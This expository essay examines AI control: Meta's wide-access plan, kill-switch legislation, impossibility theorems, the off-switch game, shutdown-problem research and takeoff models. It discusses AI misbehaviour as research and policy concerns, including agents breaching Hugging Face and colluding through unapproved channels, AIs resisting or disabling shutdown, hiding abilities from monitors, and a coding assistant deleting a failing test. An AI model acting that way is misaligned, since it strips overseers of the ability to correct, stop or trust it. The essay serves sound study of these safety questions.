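Chin and colleagues pointed out that control always means control by someone. A superintelligence could be under perfect control and still be a disaster for everyone except the few people who controlled it.

Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, starts from this fear. Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, no single superintelligence could be good to all of them. It would have to put some people's values ahead of others', and whoever directed it would decide whose. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worries him more than any specific risk that others raise. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

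This fear has some historical support. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, who can refuse orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Replacing these people with obedient AI systems would remove that check on rulers, and the more reliably the systems obeyed, the less of the check would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this fear. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies because this would concentrate power and because a fault in one of the few systems would affect everybody.

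Zuckerberg's remedy is to give everyone access to superintelligent AI. He writes that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win bad cases, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He also expects widely available AI to improve computer security by finding and repairing flaws in every system. He wants agents to share their users' goals instead of their makers', within legal and safety limits.

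The lawyer example works less well when computing power costs money. Meta plans to offer a free version of its AI and auction additional computing power. A large company could then buy far more computing power for its superintelligent lawyer than a tenant could buy for hers. She might still be better off than she is today, when she may have no lawyer, but she and the company would not be evenly matched.

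Shimabukuro (2026) reports a deeper objection from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades. Goertzel says that power can be balanced among a system's users while one company still controls the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licence, Meta can change all of them. In his essay, Zuckerberg partly anticipates this objection by promising a private mode that even Meta cannot see into, some open-source models, and a right for Meta's independent directors to approve the safety criteria for releases. But he controls the company, so he has a lot of influence over who its directors are. Open-source models answer Goertzel's objection better, because people can run them on computers other than Meta's.

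Aguirre rejects the plan altogether. Fortune (2026) quotes his reply that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment".

### Whether rival AI systems would check one another

Wide access to AI would protect people from AI itself only if AI systems restrained one another. Zuckerberg expects agents with different owners and goals to compete as businesses do, and thinks it would help if several companies trained models with different values.

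Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares this with the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family rules through a near-monopoly on dragons until it splits, leaving dragons on both sides of a civil war. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's rivals.) The comparison shows how two powers can check each other while doing terrible harm to everyone nearby, though fiction proves nothing about AI.

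Rival systems might also prefer a bargain to a fight. Suppose two equally strong AIs want the same resources, and fighting would destroy a fifth of them. Each has an even chance of winning what is left, so each can expect 40% of the original amount. If they agree to split the resources evenly, each gets 50%. People would benefit only if the agreement included them, and the AIs would have little reason to include them unless people could offer or threaten something.

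Agreements of this kind are fragile because either side may break them. Competition authorities exploit this by promising leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. The owners of AI systems could similarly reward a system that reports another, if they could tell true reports from false ones.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can act together when nobody wants them to. In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that highly capable agents can now "collaborate through unapproved channels". Those agents came from one company, so the incident does not show that rivals' agents would act together, but it is a reason not to assume that having more agents is automatically safer.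 Even rivals' agents may share the same faults because companies train their systems in similar ways, as Amodei warned.

Zuckerberg himself describes how the balance could fail. A company that lets its AI improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. With 1% of the world's computing power, that AI would match everything running on the other 99%, and with 2% it would have about twice the effective computing power of everyone else combined. A company that refused to let its AI improve itself would fall behind.

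Zuckerberg answers that several companies might reach this stage together, and that they should commit most of their computing power to people's own goals. By his own figures, though, even 98% would not be enough if the self-improving AI did not share its discoveries. The plan works only if improvements reach everyone else soon. He writes that AI companies now copy one another's innovations within months, but that might be too slow once AI is making the innovations. He also wants companies to monitor the goals of self-improving AI and to coordinate if they see signs of harm. That would require the kind of oversight that people pursuing the stepwise approach are still trying to build.

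He also argues that by the time billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers must have solved alignment, because people would not adopt agents they distrusted. But people have adopted many products that did not serve their interests. An agent that served them well until it no longer had to would also be more popular than one that misbehaved from the start.

### Whether wide access also spreads dangerous abilities

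In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that a deep understanding of nature inevitably makes both great good and great harm possible. He therefore thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence makes available, whether people or machines use it. His argument applies even if every AI obeys its user, because an obedient AI could help someone find a cheap and simple way to kill millions of people, if advanced science contains one. He adds that alignment may bring this danger closer by making AI more useful and easier to sell.

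The risk depends heavily on how many people have access to AI. Suppose one user in 10 million would try to cause a mass killing with its help, and each of those users has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year.

| People with access | Expected number who would try | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 63% |
| 1 billion, with defences that make success 100 times less likely | 100 | 1% |
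| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that when a billion people have access, defences have to work against the most dangerous few, however well-meaning the average user is.

Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and in some cases better models. This is plausible for software, since a company can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every customer. He points to Hugging Face, which used widely available models to fix its vulnerabilities after the breach. But the breach also supports the other side, because it showed how much damage capable agents can do.

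Biological threats are harder to defend against, because nobody can send a vaccine to eight billion people overnight. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there are few precedents, but notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He proposes controlling dangerous materials more tightly, approving treatments faster, and changing strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor would also place most defences outside the model. Email filters, for instance, stop many fraudulent messages regardless of who wrote them.

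Controlling materials is a good reply to Nielsen if the dangerous step needs something scarce, but it would do little against a method that used only common supplies. Waiting for harmful examples also makes sense only if the first one will be small. Nobody knows whether the kind of method Nielsen fears is possible, and the case for wide access is much stronger if it is not.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, is also very hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, which limits what any legal off switch can do.

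### An improvised shutdown in June 2026

The United States government has already caused a company to switch off its best models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

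According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to advanced AI models. On 26 June the government allowed a limited set of vetted users to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

The government said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but unclear, because export law has not traditionally treated using American software over the internet as an export.

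So an off switch can work on today's commercial AI when the company cooperates. The episode also lends some support to the fear of concentrated power, because one department shut down two products worldwide without publishing its legal reasoning, while the company was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) objects that the United States has neither a standard way to judge such risks nor proportionate remedies.

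### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, would require some AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The bill covers AI developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and applies to companies that offer such AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

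The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, up to a full shutdown, after any of these incidents:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the AI down;
- the AI does something its makers did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars of damage;
- the AI hides an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down;
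- people lose control, which includes the AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Ignoring the order could cost 20 million dollars a day, about a twentieth of what Meta expects to spend daily in 2026. Under the bill, officials should also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an older version, and weigh the risk of disrupting vital services, which would matter if a country's power grid depended on AI.

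Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposed kill switches leave unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when. Lieu's bill names the official and lists the incidents, but it defines losing control so broadly that the definition arguably covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, since its developer did not intend that goal. Officials would have to decide which of many such faults were serious, and a hostile official could use that discretion to punish a particular company.

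The bill is otherwise narrow. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and it is unclear whether that would exclude the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test but reached another company's systems. It also seems to exclude models used only internally, because it covers only companies that offer the technology to others. Yet Zuckerberg most fears a powerful model that is kept internal. Homeland Security could widen the definitions, which the bill requires it to update every year.

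Representative Ted Lieu introduced his AI kill switch bill in the House on 23 July 2026. In late November he became chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by then, somebody will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump said before the election that he would veto their bills. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) notes that AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree.

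### California's plan

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which lets companies and the public report dangerous incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and provides for fines (Governor of California, 2025).

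In September 2026 Newsom asked a panel of experts to consider a shutoff requirement. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that his order did not impose one. The panel's plan, which Newsom published on 18 November, would set minimum safety and security standards and require independent auditors to test models. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. In an emergency, the state would be able to shut down AI agents through a series of possible interventions instead of one switch.

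The audits and standards are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and they could catch some faults before anyone needed the emergency power. But California's legislature would have to turn the plan's recommendations into law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

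## What mathematical results prove about control

Lieu's bill and California's plan both assume that people could tell when an AI had become dangerous, and that the AI would then stop when ordered to. Researchers have proved theorems that bear on both assumptions. A theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only for systems that meet its conditions, so most of the debate is about whether real AI would meet them.

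### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero will finish, but one that searches for an even number ending in 7 will run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no test can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

Suppose such a test, *H*, existed. Someone could then write a program *M* that reads the text of any program and uses *H* to check whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. *M* runs forever if *H* outputs yes and stops if *H* outputs no. When *M* receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if *H* outputs that *M* will finish, and stops if *H* outputs that it won't. *H* is wrong either way, so a test that is always right cannot exist.

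### From halting to harm

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021. They imagined a perfect containment program, which would let an AI run if it was going to do no harm and would block it otherwise. Such a program needs a test for harm, and they proved that no general test exists:

1. Suppose a test called *Harm* can take any program and input, and always answer correctly whether running them would harm people.
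2. Choose any program *T* and input *I*, and ask whether *T* finishes.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* finishes, does something known to harm people.
4. The new program harms people only if *T* finishes. So *Harm*, applied to the new program, also reveals whether *T* finishes.
5. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so *Harm* cannot exist.

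To extend this to superintelligence, they assumed that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. A test for harm would therefore have to work for every possible program. They added that people may not even be able to tell when a machine is superintelligent. This limit on recognizing superintelligence follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which extends the halting result to almost any question about what programs do.

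The proof does not depend on the machine being intelligent, so it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use their phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence, but that doubt does not come from the theorem.

### Why people can still prove one program safe

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the proof but points out that engineers need to judge only the program they have built, not every possible program, and can build it in a way that makes its behaviour easier to prove. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, so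 that the proof's assumption about superintelligence would not hold.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No single method can identify the busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues' paper appeared, mathematicians had identified them only for programs with up to four internal states. The best five-state candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had proved that it was a busy beaver. An online group proved it in 2024, and a computer checked the proof. People can therefore solve such a problem one size at a time, though the effort grows without limit.

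The theorem also concerns a test that never errs in either direction. A more cautious test could reject every program it cannot prove safe, which would block all harmful programs but also many harmless ones. The Linux operating system already does this with small programs that users load into its core. For an AI, the practical question is how much useful work such a test would block.

A guard could also watch a program as it runs instead of predicting what it will do. In Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, a guard could block the harm because it is a single, clearly labelled step, but harm in the real world has no such label.

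### Proofs about real software

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Testing checks only the inputs somebody tries. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

In 2023 Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. They proposed that powerful AI write programs along with proofs that the programs are safe, and that people run only the programs whose proofs pass a check.

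People would not have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof. Computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that the checker is a small program that has itself been verified. If an AI writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the AI has to try again. This would put people in a much better position than the judges in scalable oversight, who have to decide which argument to believe.

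The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the labor it required. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. That is far more than anyone will read, but a program can check them.

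People still have to read what the proofs are about. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points into the libraries. They show that the program will exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library that compresses photographs could meet this specification and still return the wrong photograph. The proof would also not cover a fault in a real chip that the model left out.

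Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. The new proofs show that it now works for much ordinary software, but they do not resolve the further objection that a superintelligence would take the whole world as its input.

Unlike "the program does not crash," the statement "the program does not harm people" has no exact meaning. A surgical robot, for example, cuts people on purpose. A rule that allowed only beneficial cuts would need a definition of benefit, and proving that the robot follows it would require a mathematical model of how the patient's body responds. If the model left out an allergy, the patient could die even if the proof had no errors.

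Verification is therefore more promising for the barriers around an AI than for its judgement. Suppose an AI sets the dose for an insulin pump. Engineers could prove that the pump's software never releases more than a fixed amount per hour, whatever the AI orders, but they could not prove in the same way that the dose suits a patient who has just skipped lunch. The proof also would not cover an AI that persuaded a technician to replace the pump's software.

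### Yampolskiy's wider argument

Roman Yampolskiy draws a broader conclusion than Alfonseca and colleagues. *On Controllability of AI*, which he followed with a journal version in 2022, collects impossibility results from several fields and concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Stop the car":

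- **Explicit control:** it stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- **Implicit control:** it stops at the first safe place.
- **Aligned control:** it works out that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to one.
- **Delegated control:** it decides what would be best for the passenger without waiting for an order.

Further down the list, the car needs less guidance, but the passenger also has less say. Yampolskiy argues that no option on the list offers both complete safety and complete control. He also argues that explicit control leads to a paradox, because an AI ordered to disobey cannot obey without disobeying.

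The paradox is real but fairly harmless. A soldier couldn't follow that order either, and officers still control armies. Losing a say is a more serious problem, though people can choose how much say to keep in each decision. The passenger might let the car decide where it is safe to stop but insist on choosing the destination.

Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can predict every decision of a more intelligent system, since anyone who could would be just as intelligent. But control does not always require such predictions. An investor who can't predict what a brilliant trader will buy can still limit the loss by putting only 10,000 dollars in the account.

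These arguments show more convincingly that control can never be perfect than that it can never be good enough. Yampolskiy's best reply is that control would have to last indefinitely, which is why he compares it to a perpetual motion machine. If the chance of a fatal lapse were 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century would be about 37%. If the risk started at 1% and people halved it each year, the chance would be about 98%. His conclusion therefore depends on whether safety keeps improving, which no theorem settles.

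### What Ashby's law implies for human supervisors

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, may seem to prove that a simple controller can never control a complex system. Suppose a factory machine can go wrong in 1,000 ways, each of which needs a different repair, and its operator knows only 50 repairs. If a given repair has a different result for each fault, then

number of possible results ≥ number of faults / number of repairs = 1,000 / 50 = 20.

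The operator wants only one result, a working machine, so she cannot always get it. Similarly, a supervisor with few possible responses cannot control every detail of what a much more versatile AI does.

However, the operator can also cut the power. That one response turns all 1,000 faults into the same result, a stopped machine, so the condition behind the formula no longer holds. Ashby's law concerns the number of different responses a controller has, not its intelligence. It implies that steering an AI in detail takes many responses, but a supervisor can stop one with very few. She can also use other machines to add to her responses.

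She still needs to know when to cut the power, and the switch has to work. Ashby's law does not cover whether an AI would interfere with the switch.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

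Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect judge | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person stops the action only when it is bad. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

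0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that thinks it has a 40% chance of being wrong should defer only to somebody who is wrong less often than that.

The same holds at higher levels of confidence. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if the person errs less than 10% of the time. If it is 99% sure, the person must err less than 1% of the time. If it is certain, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so it gains nothing by deferring even to a person who never errs, and it loses if the person might err.

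An AI is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The danger is an overconfident AI. A robot that believed it was 99% likely to be right, but was really right 60% of the time, would ignore a person who erred 5% of the time. Acting would be worth 2 to the person on average, while waiting for their decision would be worth 5.5.

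Developers cannot secure an AI's deference by making it doubt everything, because it would then be useless. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, adding doubt to strengthen the robot's incentive to defer made it less valuable, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. In their model, the person's decision about whether to switch the robot off is also its only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide for itself.

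The most demanding assumption is that the robot already wants what is best for the person. Uncertainty alone is not enough to keep an AI under human control. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, and was unsure how, would ask people how to make them but would have no reason to let people stop production.

Later work relaxed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) again found that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. They also studied cases where communication lowers the payoff. In the example above, if the judge errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, so the robot would ask only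 if asking lowered the payoff by less than 3. For an AI that works far faster than people, the delay alone might lower it by more than that.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, and the AI can act or ask at each one. The AI's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned and does not require built-in doubt about what people want. This may be closer to how developers train agents, but they would still have to get the rewards right.

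### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues looked for designs that would be corrigible even if the AI had the wrong goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), lists their four requirements: the AI should accept correction, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

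Researchers have examined compensating the AI for being shut down. If it expects 70 units of value from continuing to run, its designers make shutdown worth 70 as well, so it has no reason to resist. But it also has no reason to keep its shutdown switch working, and would not give up even one unit to repair it if it broke.

Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks for less. His agent must shut down when somebody presses a button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved three theorems about agents with reasonably consistent preferences:

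- **Preference leads to interference.** An agent that would rather nobody pressed the button will try to prevent it, and one that would rather somebody did will try to cause it.
- **Useful agents usually have a preference.** Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more of them. It might find anything from zero to five facts before an early shutdown, or zero to five before a late one, which gives 36 pairs of outcomes to compare. It can be indifferent in at most six of these. In the other 30, it would rather have one shutdown time than the other.
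- **Patient agents will pay to interfere.** If an agent would give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow, it would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it finding those 101.

The second result assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, which means that, given any two options, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If it values them equally, the slightest improvement to one will make it prefer that one. Human preferences are often not like this. In Thornley's example, somebody might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they like mint better with the chips.

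Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes building agents that have preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between courses that end at different times. He argues that, given some further conditions, such an agent would act as if it could not affect when it was shut down. Even an agent that cared only about paperclips would not give anything up to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. This is a large advantage over the off-switch game, which needs an agent that already wants to serve people.

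Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). During training, they gave agents less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of time before shutdown. They then gave two small language models new problems in which the models could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for one model and from 42% to 23% for the other. These drops are encouraging for such a simple change, but a 23% chance of interfering with shutdown would be far too high for a dangerous system.

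Thorstad objects that these agents would waste opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 100. An ordinary agent would always press the button, but one with no preference about when it is shut down would press it half the time and collect 50.5 coins on average. The loss has no upper limit, since the 100 coins could be any larger number. The example also shows that Thornley's agents may well delay shutdown when they give up nothing by doing so. His proposal therefore protects people only where interfering with shutdown would require the agent to give up something it values.

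Thorstad also objects that Thornley's theorems describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, so they do not prove that an AI would resist in an emergency. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and an agent that cared at all about people would take it into account. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. His objection is fair against anyone who treats the theorems as a forecast. However, a request would not persuade an AI that cared only about paperclips, and Thornley designed his remedy for such cases.

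Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to show that trained agents would probably resist shutdown. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In a new situation, some of these goals may make shutdown the best choice. If such a goal's value for shutdown is swapped with its value for a state the agent could keep returning to, the result is an equally likely goal that favours avoiding shutdown, provided the agent cares enough about the future. With nine such states, shutdown would be best under at most about one goal in ten.

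Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because training shapes behaviour in new situations. For example, someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is right, so the theorem loses most of its value as a prediction. It still shows why good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas and treats a shutdown instruction as one more message from a person to an AI assistant. Under non-Archimedean values, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. An AI with such values could rank obeying a shutdown order above any amount of finished work, but developers would still need a way to train it to do so.

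### What the person at the switch has to do

Definitions of good shutdown behaviour vary in strictness. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting if it eventually shuts down, even if it first delays or manipulates people. This weaker standard is meant to help researchers show when safe behaviour in one setting will carry over to a similar one.

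Carey and Everitt use a stricter standard, *shutdown instructability*, which has three parts. The agent must obey an instruction to shut down. The person must be vigilant, meaning that she gives the instruction whenever continuing would harm her. The agent must also be cautious, so that shutting down does no harm.

An agent that meets this standard will provably benefit the person and leave her in control. It cannot harm her because, if she lets it continue, her vigilance means continuing is not harmful. If she stops it, it obeys, and its caution means stopping is not harmful.

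Two of these conditions, caution and vigilance, require more than an agent that is willing to obey. The AI that ran a country's power grid would have stopped when told to, but it would fail the caution condition because stopping would have cut off the electricity for months. Vigilance is even harder to achieve because it depends on the person as well as the AI. An AI would make vigilance impossible if it hid its mistakes from the person, and an honest AI might do the same if it worked too fast for the person to follow. Aguirre's slow chief executive is not vigilant, even though all her staff would stop if she asked.

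## How fast AI could pass human abilities

The speed of AI progress matters to control because it determines how much time people have to understand a system and correct its failures before a stronger one replaces it. Suppose a fault takes four months to find and two to repair. A developer that builds a stronger system every 18 months has time to find and repair three faults, one after another, before the next system is built. If it instead builds one every three months, it will have two stronger systems by the time it has repaired the first fault, and both may have inherited that fault.

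Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence *takeoff*. A fast takeoff might last days or months, and a slow one several years. People who want to develop control methods step by step need a fairly slow takeoff, and some of them now doubt that they will get it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Amodei thinks AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. He wants companies to slow down because he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

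### Theories of takeoff

The idea of a rapid takeoff goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

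Good's argument leaves open how much each machine improves on the last. If the first improvement adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain stays below two units no matter how many machines follow.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI could go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability within weeks or even hours, because an AI that improves its own program also gets better at improving it. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away when each fission caused slightly less than one further fission on average, but doubled every two minutes when that average reached 1.0006. A small improvement to an AI might likewise be enough to make its progress accelerate rapidly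 instead of petering out.

Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small advances by many people. He expected an AI project to gain more by trading with others than by developing everything itself, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. He still expected fast growth. He estimated that the economy had doubled about every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and that machine intelligence could shorten this to between a week and a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether the growth would happen in one place. If Hanson was right, people would not lose control to a single machine, but they would have to govern an economy that could double several times before a parliament could pass a law.

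In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even a slow takeoff would bring very rapid change.

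Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world in a year, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. He also argued that AI progress need not resemble the jump from apes to humans, in which a small change to the brain made a huge difference. Evolution was hardly selecting for the ability to develop technology, he reasoned, so that ability could appear suddenly once other changes made it possible. AI developers aim directly at useful abilities, so they should find weak versions first.

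A slow takeoff would give people warnings, and weaker systems to practise on. But Christiano's definition is based on how fast the whole economy grows, and AI research can speed up while hospitals and banks are slowly adopting older systems. A company might then get from useful assistants to superintelligence while world output grew at its usual rate. Everyone outside the company would experience a fast takeoff, even though its staff would have seen a series of modest improvements.

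### A model of AI that improves its own software

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses an economic model to make Good's argument more exact. The model starts when AI can do all the research needed to improve AI software, including algorithms, training methods and data. It holds the number and quality of chips fixed and tests whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

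In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers take two months and make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows down only if they get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

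In the general version, *A* is the quality of the software, measured by how much research AI can do on the fixed chips, and *X* is all the research anyone has ever done on it. They are related by

*A* = *X*^*r*,

where *r* is the number of times software doubles when accumulated research doubles once. The time for each doubling follows in three steps:

1. For *A* to double, *X* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last.
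2. AI does research at a rate proportional to *A*, so it works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but AI does the research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes one month, an assumption Eth and Davidson use for illustration.

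| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (32 times better) | Time for ten doublings (1,024 times better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 53 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.3 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

For any *r* above 1, the doublings become so short that the model predicts infinite progress within a finite time, a little over nine months at *r* = 1.2. Infinite progress is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point, and the model is useful for the period before that.

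An explosion and a fizzle would look similar at first. The second doubling takes 27 days at *r* = 1.2 and 36 days at *r* = 0.8, and measurements of AI progress are too rough to reliably distinguish the two. People might have to decide whether to intervene before they knew which was happening.

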